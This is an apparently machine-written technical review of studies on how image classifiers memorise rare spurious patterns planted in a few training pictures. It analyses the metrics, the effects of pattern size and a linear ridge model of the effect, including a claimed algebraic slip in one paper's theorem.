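Hartley and Tsaftaris also tested whether it matters which picture contains the feature. They expected a feature to be easier to learn from a picture that is hard for the network to classify. They measured difficulty by self-influence, which is how much training on a picture changes the network's error on that same picture. They estimated it by summing the squared gradients of the picture's loss at ten points in training, weighted by the learning rate. The correlation between self-influence and M was 0.43 on MNIST, and they found no correlation on the other datasets.

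Adding the letter could greatly increase a picture's self-influence. After the letter was added to the MNIST picture with the lowest self-influence and the network was retrained, that picture's self-influence rose from 10⁻¹³ to 75,000. The picture with the highest self-influence rose only from 66,000 to 75,000. This is only one picture of each kind, but it suggests that a picture's original difficulty predicts so little because a very easy digit may stop being easy once it has a letter in the corner.

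### Five datasets and a simpler score

For the 2023 study, Hartley and colleagues replaced the divergence with a difference in probability:

M = average of [P(y | with feature) − P(y | clean)]

The average is over training pictures with the same label as the altered one. This score has a direction, so it measures a link to the class. An M of 0.03 means a rise of three percentage points. A feature counted as memorised if the rise was significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed t-test.

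The experiments used two datasets of images that contain personal information and one artificial dataset. Celeb-A contains celebrity faces, which the network had to classify as attractive or not. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, to which the invented name JOHN was added. The artificial dataset, "two moons", contains points in two classes.

| Dataset | Network | Training runs | Share counted as memorised | Average M |
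| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two moons | MLP | 1,000 | 65% | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small CNN | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| Celeb-A | ResNet18 | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
| CheXpert | DenseNet121 | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

The shares are hard to interpret because the study reports no control networks trained without the feature, and the new score no longer compares the feature with random patches. A mark may happen to raise the probability of a given class even in a network that has never encountered it, and with enough pictures a t-test will find even a tiny rise significant. This could explain some of the 46% on CIFAR-10. The effects on faces and X-rays are also very small, at one percentage point or less, and the share on Fashion-MNIST is two networks out of ten.

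Hartley and colleagues also give a version of the score for outsiders who lack the training data. Outsiders do not know the label, so they calculate the average change in probability for each class on pictures from another dataset and take the largest. This largest change is never negative, because the probabilities always add up to 1. A positive value alone is therefore not evidence that the network learned the pattern. The researchers compared the two scores using ten networks per dataset. The scores were correlated on Celeb-A, but the outsider's score was less accurate on CIFAR-10.

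On the X-rays they also used GradCAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction. They put JOHN on one training X-ray and a black rectangle in the same place on all the others. In the three networks they illustrate, GradCAM highlighted the name for consolidation, a sign of lung disease. When they removed the name from the training X-ray, it highlighted the patient's body instead. On test X-rays with the name added, the heatmaps also did not highlight the body. These results show that the networks reacted to the name in new images, but not how often it would change a diagnosis.

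### A new feature in an empty place

Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that networks learn the letter, even though they don't need it, because it is an easy shortcut. No other picture contains the letter, so it distinguishes the altered picture from the rest. Whether a network learns this shortcut may depend on its starting weights or on when the picture appears during training.

Hartley and colleagues tested one condition for this on the two moons dataset. The x and y coordinates of each point determine its class, and they added a third coordinate, z, that is unrelated to the class. Of 500 networks, 82.6% counted as having memorised the feature when z was 1 for one training point and 0 for all the others. When the other points had random values of z, the share fell to 41.4%. They conclude that networks memorise a feature more readily when it belongs to a rare concept. So the name JOHN on one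 film is more likely to have an effect if no other film has any writing on it than if many films have other names.

A network can pass this test by luck. If z is always 0 in training, the weights attached to it keep their random starting values, so setting z to 1 shifts the output in an arbitrary direction, which is sometimes the right one. The difference between the two shares is therefore more informative than either share alone. Luck may also account for some of the roughly 40% of networks found to have memorised the feature after the first epoch.

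The plots of the two-moons networks are clearer evidence of a link. In a network that had memorised the feature, the class boundary was in a very different place at z = 1 than at z = 0, and points from the opposite class fell on the wrong side.

Hartley and colleagues also removed the letter's pixels one at a time from test pictures. Removing even one pixel lowered the score significantly, and they conclude that the network had memorised the whole letter exactly. But a network that added up evidence from each pixel would also respond less to an incomplete letter.

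### A theory of one example

*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) derives mathematically when a model links a feature to the label of the one training example that had it. The paper represents a picture as z = [x, y], where x is the part that determines the label g and y is an irrelevant part, such as a frame of random noise around the picture. Every training picture has a different y, so each irrelevant feature occurs in only one example.

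The models have the form f(z) = φ(z)·θ. The feature map φ turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights θ until the model fits every training label exactly. In a random-features model, φ is a layer of units with fixed random weights. In neural-tangent-kernel (NTK) regression, φ comes from a linear approximation of a network around its starting weights. This approximation describes a network whose weights barely change during training.

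The first quantity in the theory is stability, the change in the model's output at z when z₁ joins the training set:

S₁(z) = f(z, trained with z₁) − f(z, trained without z₁)

A stable model has a small S₁. The model trained with z₁ predicts that example's label, g₁, exactly, so S₁(z₁) is the error the model would have made on z₁ without training on it. The average of S₁(z₁)² is the generalisation error R, the usual measure of how badly a model does on new data.

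The other quantity is feature alignment, which measures how similar two pictures are to the model once everything that the other training pictures explain has been taken away:

F(z, z₁) = φ(z)·Pφ(z₁) / ‖Pφ(z₁)‖²

Here P removes from φ(z₁) whatever is a combination of the other pictures' features. The alignment of z₁ with itself is 1. Bombari and Mondelli prove that

S₁(z) = F(z, z₁) × S₁(z₁)

When z₁ joins the training set, the weights must change so that the model fits its label, g₁, while still fitting all the other labels. The weights can therefore move only in directions that leave the model's outputs on the other training pictures unchanged. Training finds the solution nearest to the starting weights, so the weights move along Pφ(z₁). The size of the change depends on the error to correct, S₁(z₁). The effect on any other picture depends on how far its features point in the same direction,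 which is the alignment.

Now take a new picture with the old frame, [x_new, y₁]. Bombari and Mondelli prove that for very large models and datasets its alignment with z₁ is close to a constant γ, which is the same for nearly all pictures. The output on the new picture is then the output without z₁ plus γ times the error on z₁. That error contains the label g₁, so the label leaks into the output through the frame:

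Cov(f([x_new, y₁]), g₁) ≤ γ √R √Var(g₁)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the output and the label vary together. The inequality sets an upper limit on memorisation that contains the square root of the generalisation error, although the paper summarises memorisation as proportional to the error itself, with a constant set by the model. The idea is that a model needs the frame only to the extent that it could not predict the label without it.

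For NTK regression they have an exact formula for the constant:

γ = α × (Σ μ_l² α^l) / (Σ μ_l²), summing from l = 1

α is the share of the input that the irrelevant part takes up. The numbers μ_l describe the shape of the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its weighted sum: they say how much of its derivative consists of each Hermite polynomial, a standard family of curves that bend more as l increases. If only l = 1 contributes, γ is α². If only l = 7 contributes, it is α⁸. With noise over half the input, that is 0.25 in one case and 0.004 in the other. For random features they prove only that γ lies between a positive lower limit and 1.

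Bombari and Mondelli trained models on pictures that each had a different frame of noise. They then blacked out everything except the frame of a training picture and counted how often the model still gave that picture's label. Since the picture itself is gone, this tests whether the model has linked the frame to the class. As the training set grew, accuracy on new pictures rose and accuracy from the frame alone fell. The same happened with ordinary MLPs, CNNs and ResNets. Each frame occurred only once whatever the size of the training set, so the strength of the link did not depend only on the number of examples containing it. The added pictures had noise frames too, so dilution with clean pictures does not explain the drop.

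Applied directly, the NTK formula predicts that the letter A has almost no effect. The letter covers 25 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture, so α is 0.03 and α² is 0.001. But the theory assumes that every picture has noise where the letter is, and the corners of MNIST pictures are almost always black. Suppose that φ leaves pictures unchanged, and that the other pictures are all black in the corner but together cover every possible variation elsewhere. Then P removes everything from the altered picture except the letter, and the alignment of any new picture with the same letter is exactly 1. This agrees with the two-moons experiment, where random values in the third coordinate halved the share of networks that counted as having memorised the feature.

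### Where the memory is in the network

Hartley and Tsaftaris looked for units that respond to the letter in the last hidden layer of their MLPs. They trained 100 networks from the same seed, each with the letter in a different picture, and recorded which units became active when they added the letter to clean pictures. One unit responded to the letter but not to random patches. Another responded to both, and probably detects that something is in the corner. The first unit is evidence that the networks react to the letter specifically, but this does not show that the unit affects the networks' answers.

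*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of switching off a few units in a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers set to zero the one to three channels (outputs of individual convolutional filters) with the largest weights or the largest gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points on the minority groups, the birds on the wrong background, and by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. Replacing the channels' weights with small random values had a similar effect.

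The stronger evidence that these channels help the network to recall particular training pictures is that when You and colleagues altered them, accuracy on minority pictures fell in training but stayed fairly stable on new pictures, as one would expect if they did. The larger change in the minority groups does not prove this on its own. Even in training, the network correctly classified only 48% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, compared with over 97% in the majority groups, so many minority pictures were probably close enough to the decision boundary for a small change to push them across it.

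That experiment involved recall of whole pictures that are exceptions to a widespread correlation. A planted letter is the opposite case, because the one picture that contains it fits the correlation. The experiment makes it plausible that a few units could hold a rare link. A direct test would be to switch off the unit that responds to the letter and measure whether adding the letter still raises the probability of the class.

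## How the size of the pattern changes the number needed

One or a few examples were enough for a network to learn some patterns but not others. An obvious difference between the patterns is how much they change a picture, and Yang and colleagues propose that networks learn larger patterns more easily. Their data fit this idea, but do not separate a pattern's size from how widely it is spread over the picture, or give the number of examples needed at each size.

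### Measuring the size

The simplest measure of size would be the Euclidean norm of the pattern itself. That overstates the change wherever the picture is already bright, because the program caps every pixel at 1. A pixel with a value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, however bright the pattern is at that point. Yang and colleagues therefore use an empirical norm, which is the average distance between a test picture x and the same picture with the pattern p added:

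empirical norm = average over x of ‖clip(x + p) − x‖

Here clip is the function that caps the pixel values.

| Pattern | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 (small square) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| S2 (small square) | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| S3 (small square) | 5.00 | 4.34 |
| R1 (noise up to 0.25) | 3.88 | 7.72 |
| R2 (noise up to 0.5) | 7.70 | 14.54 |
| R3 (noise up to 1) | 15.19 | 23.20 |
| Inv (shaped like a one) | 5.98 | 8.00 |

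On Fashion-MNIST, the norm is 7.40 for R2, 13.65 for R3 and 4.44 for Inv. All three are lower than on MNIST, probably because clothes fill more of the picture than digits do and leave less room for brightening.

The squares have norms of 1, 3 and 5 on MNIST, as one, nine and 25 fully white pixels would, because they sit in a corner that is almost always black.

R3's pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average square is 1/3. On a black picture of 784 pixels, the pattern's norm would be about √(784/3), or 16.2. On a digit, the norm falls to 15.19 because clipping limits how much the pattern can brighten the strokes.

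Clipping matters much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so R3 would have a norm of 32 on a black picture. At a mid-grey value of 0.5, clipping reduces any noise above 0.5 to 0.5, which halves the average squared change. An entirely mid-grey picture would therefore give a norm of 32/√2 = 22.6, close to the 23.20 in the table. The norm of R3 before clipping would have overstated its effect by 38% on CIFAR-10 and by 6% on MNIST. R1 is too faint to reach the cap often, so its error is about 4% on both.

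Computing the empirical norm requires the same picture with and without the pattern. The NICO++ photographs have no matching copies without the grass or dim light, so the norm can't measure the size of these natural patterns.

### Three correlations from seven patterns

To test their idea, Yang and colleagues averaged each pattern's spurious scores over the different numbers of altered examples, then calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and the norms separately for each dataset. The last column below adds a 95% interval from Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation.

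| Dataset | Correlation | Reported p-value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.91 | below 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.84 | below 0.02 | 0.24 to 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | below 0.01 | 0.87 to 0.997 |

The intervals are wide because each correlation is calculated from only seven points, one per pattern. Training more networks would make each point more precise but would not add more points. The three datasets are not independent tests because they use the same seven patterns.

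R3 also has a large influence on these correlations, and accounts for two-thirds of the variation in norm on MNIST. If the other six patterns all had the same score and only R3 scored higher, the correlation on MNIST would still be 0.88, close to the 0.91 that Yang and colleagues found. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 0.82, further below the observed 0.98, so the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that scores rise with norm across the whole range.

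Averaging scores over different numbers of examples is a bigger problem because it hides how many are needed. Suppose one pattern scores 0 with one altered picture and 0.2 with 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100, while another scores 0 with up to ten pictures, 0.1 with 20 and 0.9 with 100. Both average 0.17, but the network needs at most three examples to start learning the first pattern and more than ten to start learning the second. Norm can therefore correlate strongly with the average score even if it has little to do with the number of examples at which learning begins.

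The average may also include each pattern's baseline score at zero examples. Yang and colleagues report that patterns with a large norm, such as R3, noticeably lower accuracy even in networks trained on no altered pictures. R3 may therefore start with a higher score than the squares. Subtracting the baselines before averaging would remove this difference.

### Size or spread

To explain why noise scores higher than the squares, Yang and colleagues suggest in their main text that networks may learn dispersed patterns more easily than concentrated ones, and in an appendix they propose the pattern's norm as the reason. The two explanations are hard to separate using the seven patterns, because the largest patterns also cover the whole picture. A variable that is 1 for the three noise images and 0 for the other patterns has a correlation with the norm of 0.60 on MNIST and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.

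The most useful comparison is between R1 and S3 on MNIST. R1 covers the whole picture but has a norm of only 3.88, while S3 is confined to a corner and has a norm of 5.00. Networks should need fewer examples to learn S3 than R1 if size matters more than spread, and more if spread matters more. R1 and Inv on CIFAR-10 are another useful pair because they have almost the same norm (7.72 and 8.00), but Inv is much more concentrated. Yang and colleagues plot the scores of individual patterns but do not discuss either pair.

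Even a clear result from comparing R1 and S3 would leave some doubt, because the two patterns are also in different places. Training on clean digits hardly changes the weights for the black corner where S3 sits, but it changes many of the weights for R1.

The answer may also depend on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, each first-layer weight changes in proportion to its pixel's value. One altered picture therefore changes a unit's response to the pattern in proportion to the pattern's squared norm, apart from a term for the pattern's overlap with the rest of the picture. The squared norm is 25 for S3 and 15 for R1, which favours S3.

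Adam, the optimiser in the main experiments, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the simplest case, all the weights move by about the same amount, and the response grows with the sum of the pixel changes instead of the sum of their squares. That sum is 25 for S3 and about 98 for R1, which reverses the order given by the sum of squares. This calculation is only a guess, because it ignores the training on clean pictures in between. Still, "size" may need a different definition for each optimiser, so an experimenter should compare R1 and S3 with both optimisers.

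### Changing a cue's size but not its reliability

Research on widespread correlations has studied size with better controls. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. Each example in the paper's artificial datasets has two features. The core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut agrees no more often than that.

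Each feature's value multiplies a random direction in an input of 100 numbers, and the experimenters can scale either feature by a chosen factor. Scaling makes a feature larger without spreading it over more inputs, so this experiment varies size alone. The experimenters compared how much the trained network used the shortcut with how much the best possible linear rule used it. They found that rule by linear discriminant analysis.

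An eight-layer MLP depended more on the larger of two equally reliable features. With enough stretching, it depended more on the larger feature even when that feature was less reliable. A shortcut that was 64 times as large as the core feature and correct 85% of the time still had more influence than it should have. This is good evidence that size matters when spread stays the same, though a factor of 64 is far outside the range of the planted patterns, whose norms differ by a factor of 15 on MNIST.

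The researchers then trained a ResNet18 on pictures that each contained a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape depending on one of the features. They varied the area of the shortcut shape from 400 to 2,000 pixels. The larger the shape, the more the network relied on it. When the shortcut shape had four times the area of the other shape, the network favoured it even when it was less reliable. But a shape with four times the area and the same contrast also has twice the norm, so size and spread change together in these pictures, as they do in the seven planted patterns.

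Hermann and colleagues took the idea from Wolff and Wolff (2022), whose *Signal strength and noise drive feature preference in CNN image classifiers* found that networks favour the object with more pixels when two objects in a picture point to different labels. Hermann and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A developmentally-inspired examination of shape versus texture bias in machines*, that changed contrast but not area. It gave trained networks pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and made the texture in the background gradually fainter. The networks went by shape more often as the background texture became fainter. The experiment changed the pictures at test time, so it measures how strongly a trained network responds to a cue, not how easily it learns one.

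The Waterbirds tests used images closer to ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% reliable, varied how reliable the background was, and altered the background in six ways, with at least 500 training runs for each. They measured accuracy on pictures in which the bird and the background did not match. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, or when the background had parts missing, was grey instead of coloured, lacked fine detail, or contained added noise.

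The last two results are hard to explain by norm alone. Most of the variation in a natural photograph is in its coarse structure, so removing fine detail should change the background's norm very little. Adding noise increases the background's pixel variation, yet the networks used the background less. The size of the informative part of the cue relative to the variation around it seems to be what matters. A planted pattern is identical each time, apart from clipping and augmentation, which may partly explain why so few examples are enough.

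*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) draws a related distinction between degrading a cue and making it less reliable. A blurred or faint cue can still predict the label perfectly. Likewise, making a planted pattern fainter reduces its visibility but leaves its reliability at 100%. The paper hypothesizes that a cue's reliability early in training shapes how much a model depends on it later.

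These experiments tested which of two cues a network would use when both were present throughout the training data, not how many examples it needed to learn one. A pattern in three of 60,000 pictures hardly competes with the shape of the digit, because almost every picture lacks the pattern. The availability experiments make it more plausible that a larger pattern takes fewer examples, but they don't show how many fewer.

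### Why size might matter

Two theories describe the effect of size, and at first they seem to disagree. Hermann and colleagues analyse very wide networks with two layers, for which the NTK approximation holds. They prove that a linear network has no preference for the more available feature. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

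a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is the factor by which a feature is stretched and μ measures how far apart it puts the two classes, which determines how reliable it is. A feature that is right 60% of the time has a μ of 0.25, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28. The weaker feature would have to be just over five times as large to have more influence. The result gives only the direction of the preference. The proof replaces the network's kernel with a simpler curve, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it says little about how strong the effect is in a real network.

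Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, do find an effect of size in linear networks. They treat the data as clusters of similar pictures. Suppose a cluster makes up a share π of the data, its centre is at a distance ‖μ‖ from the origin, and the centres of different clusters lie in perpendicular directions. The weight that the best linear model gives to that cluster's direction has the magnitude

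w = π‖μ‖ / (V + π‖μ‖²)

where V is the average variance within the clusters. Multiplying by ‖μ‖ gives the model's response to a picture at the centre of the cluster:

response = π‖μ‖² / (V + π‖μ‖²)

For a rare cluster, π‖μ‖² is much smaller than V, so the response is roughly π‖μ‖²/V. Doubling the pattern's size, ‖μ‖, then roughly quadruples the response, so a larger pattern could make up for fewer examples. If V is zero, the response is 1 for a pattern of any size.

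This largely resolves the disagreement, because the proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes very small variance. Lim and colleagues consider such an assumption risky for real data, where pictures in the same cluster vary a good deal. Stretching also differs from planting a brighter pattern because it enlarges a feature's random variation along with its signal, and a linear model can cancel that with smaller weights. Brightening the pattern leaves the variation in the clean pictures unchanged.

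The formula is only a rough guide to rare patterns, because Lim and colleagues developed it to explain shortcuts present in most of the data, and because an altered zero is a zero with something added rather than a cluster in a direction of its own. Their experiments show that networks can learn a small cue if it is common enough. In one dataset, a 3-by-3-pixel patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of the others. In a small CNN, the components that networks learn fastest responded mainly to the patch.

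*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) measures a cue's prominence by its share of the variation in a dataset, and argues that networks first learn the features with the largest shares. In its version of MNIST, 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 are red and 90% of the others are green, and colour accounts for 25.43% of the variation. Three pictures with R3 would account for well under 0.1% of the variation in ordinary MNIST, so a network that simply learnt the most variable features first would reach R3 very late. This account therefore doesn't explain why three pictures are enough, but it may still help to rank the patterns. A rare pattern adds variation roughly equal to the number of altered pictures times the pattern's squared norm, and on that measure three pictures with R3 are equivalent to about 28 with S3.

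### One pattern at several strengths

A better test would vary only the brightness of one pattern and record the number of examples needed at each level. S3 on MNIST is a good choice because it sits in a black corner of the image, so clipping would barely affect it. At 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% brightness, its norm would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The numbers of altered pictures should be closer together than those Yang and colleagues used, especially between 20 and 100, where an MLP may begin to learn S3. They could be 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 70, 100, 200 and 500. With ten networks for each combination, the experiment would need 700 small MLPs. The outcome would be the smallest number of examples at which the average spurious score exceeds its value at zero examples by a margin chosen in advance. If the faintest squares never reach that margin, the experimenter should report "more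 than 500" rather than leave them out.

A larger pattern, such as a brighter square, changes the weights more in training and also produces a larger response from the same weights at test time, so each network needs two tests. Testing each network with the square at its training strength would combine the two effects, while testing every network with the square at full brightness would show how much the networks had learnt.

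With little extra work, the same experiment could separate the effect of a pattern's norm from the effect of how many pixels it covers. If S2 is nine white pixels, it has the same norm as the 25-pixel S3 at 60% brightness, and S1 has the same norm as S3 at 20%. The patterns in each pair should need about the same number of examples if only the norm matters, but the fainter, wider square should need fewer if covering more pixels helps. The experimenter could extend the range with patterns of 100 pixels at 50% brightness or 225 at 33%, which have the same norm as S3 at full strength, and scatter the pixels around the black margins to keep them away from the digits. Running these comparisons with both Adam and plain gradient descent would show whether the result depends on the optimiser.

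One could then plot the number of examples needed against the norm, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line with a slope of −1 would mean that doubling the norm halves the number of examples, and a slope of −2 would mean that doubling the norm cuts the number to a quarter.

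## A linear model that ties the number of examples to the size of the pattern

The third version of the paper by Yang and colleagues contains a linear model that predicts a slope of −2 on such a plot. This prediction follows from the paper's equations but not from its printed theorem, which has an algebraic slip.

### Two classes and one pattern

The model has two classes of equal size, labelled −1 and +1, and +1 is the target class. Each example consists of two lists of numbers. The first list holds the real feature. Its numbers are Gaussian with variance σ_inv², and its mean is −x_inv in class −1 and x_inv in class +1. The second list holds the spurious pattern. Its numbers are Gaussian with variance σ_sp², and its mean is x_sp in a fraction γ of target-class examples and zero in every other example.

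The learner is a linear function h with one weight per number and a constant β₀. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

½ × average of (h − y)² + ½λ × (sum of squared weights)

where y is the label and λ sets the strength of the penalty, much as a weight-decay coefficient does. Yang and colleagues analyse the best h for the whole distribution, as if the training set were infinite.

The prediction difference measures the link by how much h rises when the pattern is added to an example. In a linear model, h rises by the same amount for every example, so the spurious score can only be 0 or 1.

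### Solving the equations

Five abbreviations keep the algebra short:

- A = ‖x_inv‖², the squared norm of the real feature
- S = ‖x_sp‖², the squared norm of the pattern
- p = σ_inv² + λ
- q = σ_sp² + λ
- g = γ/2, the altered examples' share of the whole training set

The best weights are multiples of the two averages, a·x_inv for the real feature and b·x_sp for the pattern. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives three linear equations:

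(p + A)a + gSb = 1

qb + g(aA + bS + β₀ − 1) = 0

β₀ + gSb = 0

The third equation gives β₀ = −gSb, and the first gives a = (1 − gSb)/(p + A). Putting both into the second leaves an equation for b alone:

b × [(q + g(1−γ)S)(p + A) + g²pS] = gp

Adding the pattern raises h by bS, so the prediction difference is

PD = gpS / [(q + g(1−γ)S)(p + A) + g²pS]

When γ is small, this is approximately a product of two simpler fractions:

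PD ≈ p/(p + A) × gS/(q + gS)

The first fraction is the error that the real feature leaves. Without the pattern, the average output for the target class is A/(p + A), which falls short of the label by p/(p + A). The pattern helps only by making up this shortfall. If the real feature identified the class perfectly and there were no penalty, p would be zero and the model would give the pattern no weight.

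The second fraction rises from 0 towards 1 as altered examples are added. It has the same form as the response that Lim and colleagues derived for a rare cluster. The number of altered examples and the squared norm of the pattern appear in this fraction only as a product, so multiplying either by ten has the same effect.

### The slip in the printed theorem

The three equations in the paper are correct, but the solution printed after them is not. Multiplied out, the denominator of PD should be

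pq + qA + g(1−g)pS + g(1−γ)SA

The printed denominator has S in place of A in the second and fourth terms. The two versions agree only when the pattern and the real feature have the same norm.

The slip changes the model's prediction about pattern size. For small γ, the printed approximation is γpS / [2q(p + S)], which levels off at γp/(2q) as the pattern grows, so past a certain size, a larger pattern would hardly reduce the number of examples needed. The corrected approximation is γpS / [2q(p + A)], which rises in proportion to S as long as gS is well below q. This agrees better with Yang and colleagues' finding that patterns with larger norms have higher scores.

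Their accuracy formulas escape the slip, because they depend only on the ratios a/b and β₀/b, which are correct in the paper. But those formulas have a separate mistake: they contain fourth powers of the norms where the variance of the output calls for squares. That variance is

s² = a²Aσ_inv² + b²Sσ_sp²

With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, spurious test accuracy, which is accuracy on class −1 with the pattern added, is

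Φ([aA − (1−g)bS] / s)

and clean test accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified examples, is the average of Φ([aA + gbS]/s) and Φ([aA − gbS]/s).

### Worked numbers

One of the paper's illustrations uses S = 5, σ_inv² = 0.5 and σ_sp² = 0.1. Taking A = 1 and λ = 0 as well, the corrected formulas give:

| Spurious share γ | S | Prediction difference | Clean test accuracy | Spurious test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
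| 0 | 5 | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.008 | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.067 | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 0.17 | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.25 | 92.1% | 81.5% |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.067 | 92.1% | 89.8% |

The last row has a tenth as many altered examples as the third and a pattern with ten times the squared norm, and the two rows' results are the same to the precision shown. Under the printed theorem, however, raising S from 5 to 50 with γ = 0.001 would lower the prediction difference from 0.0022 to 0.0020.

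The shortfall in this example is 0.5/1.5, or one third, and the prediction difference reaches half of it near γ = 0.04. In general the half-way point is where gS = q, which means

γ ≈ 2q/S, or qN/S altered examples in a training set of N

The prediction difference is limited to one third only while γ is small. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.50, because a pattern that appears in half of the target class is a good predictor by itself.

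Clean accuracy hardly changes in any row, so a developer who tested only on unmodified examples would not notice the link.

### What three in 60,000 would require

With these settings, S/q is 50, so a training set of 60,000 would need 1,200 altered examples to reach the half-way point, far more than the few that were enough in the experiments. For three examples to be enough, S/q would have to be about 20,000. MNIST has ten classes instead of two, which changes the shortfall, but the balance between gS and q stays the same if g is the altered pictures' share of the whole training set.

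A ratio of 20,000 is plausible for a square in the corner of an MNIST picture, because the pixels there are almost always black. S3 has a squared norm of 25, so q would have to be 0.00125. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about nine of the 255 steps between black and white. The corner pixels could easily vary less than that. Yang and colleagues match the small squares to the case σ_sp = 0, where q is λ and only the penalty limits the weights.

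Real pictures don't have the same variance everywhere, but the equations are easy to extend. If pixel i varies independently with variance v_i and the pattern raises it by s_i, then the ratio S/q becomes a sum over pixels:

Σ s_i² / (v_i + λ)

A few pixels with very low variance can make up most of this sum. With no penalty, a pixel that the pattern raises by 1 contributes 10 if its variance is 0.1 and 10,000 if its variance is 0.0001. Two pixels with variance 0.0001 are therefore enough to account for the whole 20,000.

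This may also explain why an MLP learns R3 from so few MNIST images, since noise over the whole image also covers the margins, where pixels barely vary. An experiment could test this by adding noise of the same norm to only the margins, then to only the centre. If the linear model is a good guide, the MLP should need about as few examples to learn the margin noise as the full pattern, and many more to learn the centre noise.

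The explanation does not extend easily to CIFAR-10, because photographs have no margin that is always black. The extra brightness that survives random cropping is also hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between them.

### No counterexamples

The second of the three equations shows why a rare pattern meets so little resistance. It can be rearranged as

qb = g × (1 − average output on the altered examples)

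The right-hand side is the pull towards the pattern, which comes from the remaining error on the altered examples. The left-hand side is the resistance to that pull, which comes only from the penalty and the random variation in the pattern's coordinates. The thousands of clean examples add to the resistance through that variation, so they add nothing if the coordinates do not vary.

Counterexamples would change this. Suppose that the pattern also appears in examples of class −1, and that these make up a share k of the training set. For small shares, the same derivation gives

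PD ≈ p/(p + A) × (g − k)S / (q + (g + k)S)

If q is negligible and three target-class examples carry the pattern, one counterexample halves the prediction difference and three cancel it. Adding thousands of clean examples does not reduce the difference if the pattern's coordinates are zero in those examples.

### Steep but smooth

As long as q is above zero, neither the formula's value nor its slope jumps between γ = 0 and γ = 1, because the formula is a ratio of two polynomials in γ whose denominator is never zero in that range. Yang and colleagues call the rise near γ = 0 a phase transition and conclude that the effect is "spontaneous rather than gradual", but in physics a phase transition requires a jump in a quantity or its rate of change.

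The curve is steepest at γ = 0, where its slope in the worked example is 8.3. By γ = 0.04, the slope has fallen to about a quarter of that. So the first altered example has the largest effect, and while γ is small, each further one adds a little less. The curve therefore has no threshold below which altered examples have almost no effect.

The rise can look like a jump for two reasons. First, the paper's illustration runs from γ = 0 to γ = 0.5, and with S/q = 20,000 the half-way point is at γ = 0.0001, too close to the left edge to see. Second, the spurious score applies a threshold to the prediction difference, which rises smoothly. In the worked example, the threshold is 0.1 and the difference reaches it at γ ≈ 0.017, so the score switches from 0 to 1 there. A different threshold would move the switch.

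A true jump does occur if q is exactly zero, because any γ above zero then gives a prediction difference of at least p/(p + A), whatever the size of the pattern. So the phrase describes a limiting case that very quiet pixels with no weight decay may approach. Yang and colleagues estimate where the steep part of the curve ends, and one term of that estimate is q/S, which is also the scale of the half-way point. They correctly describe a rise within a very narrow interval, and the length of that interval is the useful quantity.

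### Noise and ridge

In the model, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs or increasing λ should weaken the link. Both have the same effect on the learnt weights, although Yang and colleagues treat them as separate. Noise of variance τ² on the training inputs raises both σ_inv² and σ_sp² by τ². The equations contain these variances only in the sums σ_inv² + λ and σ_sp² + λ, so training with that noise and no penalty gives the same solution as training on the original data with λ = τ².

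The paper reports that noise lowers accuracy, while ridge sometimes improves it. This difference arises because its analysis also adds the noise to the test examples. In the worked example, with no altered examples and a noise variance of 0.5, accuracy would fall from 92.1% to 84.1% if the noise were added at test time too, but would not fall if it were added only in training.

Whether a larger λ helps depends on which part of the input varies more. The table below compares a noisy real feature with a precise one, using γ = 0.01, S = 5 and σ_sp² = 0.1. Ridge shrinks the whole output, so the table also gives the prediction difference as a percentage of aA, the real feature's contribution to the output.

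| λ | PD, σ_inv² = 0.5 | As % of aA | PD, σ_inv² = 0.01 | As % of aA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.067 | 10.0% | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 6.7% | 0.011 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.013 | 3.3% | 0.011 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.6% | 0.002 | 2.5% |

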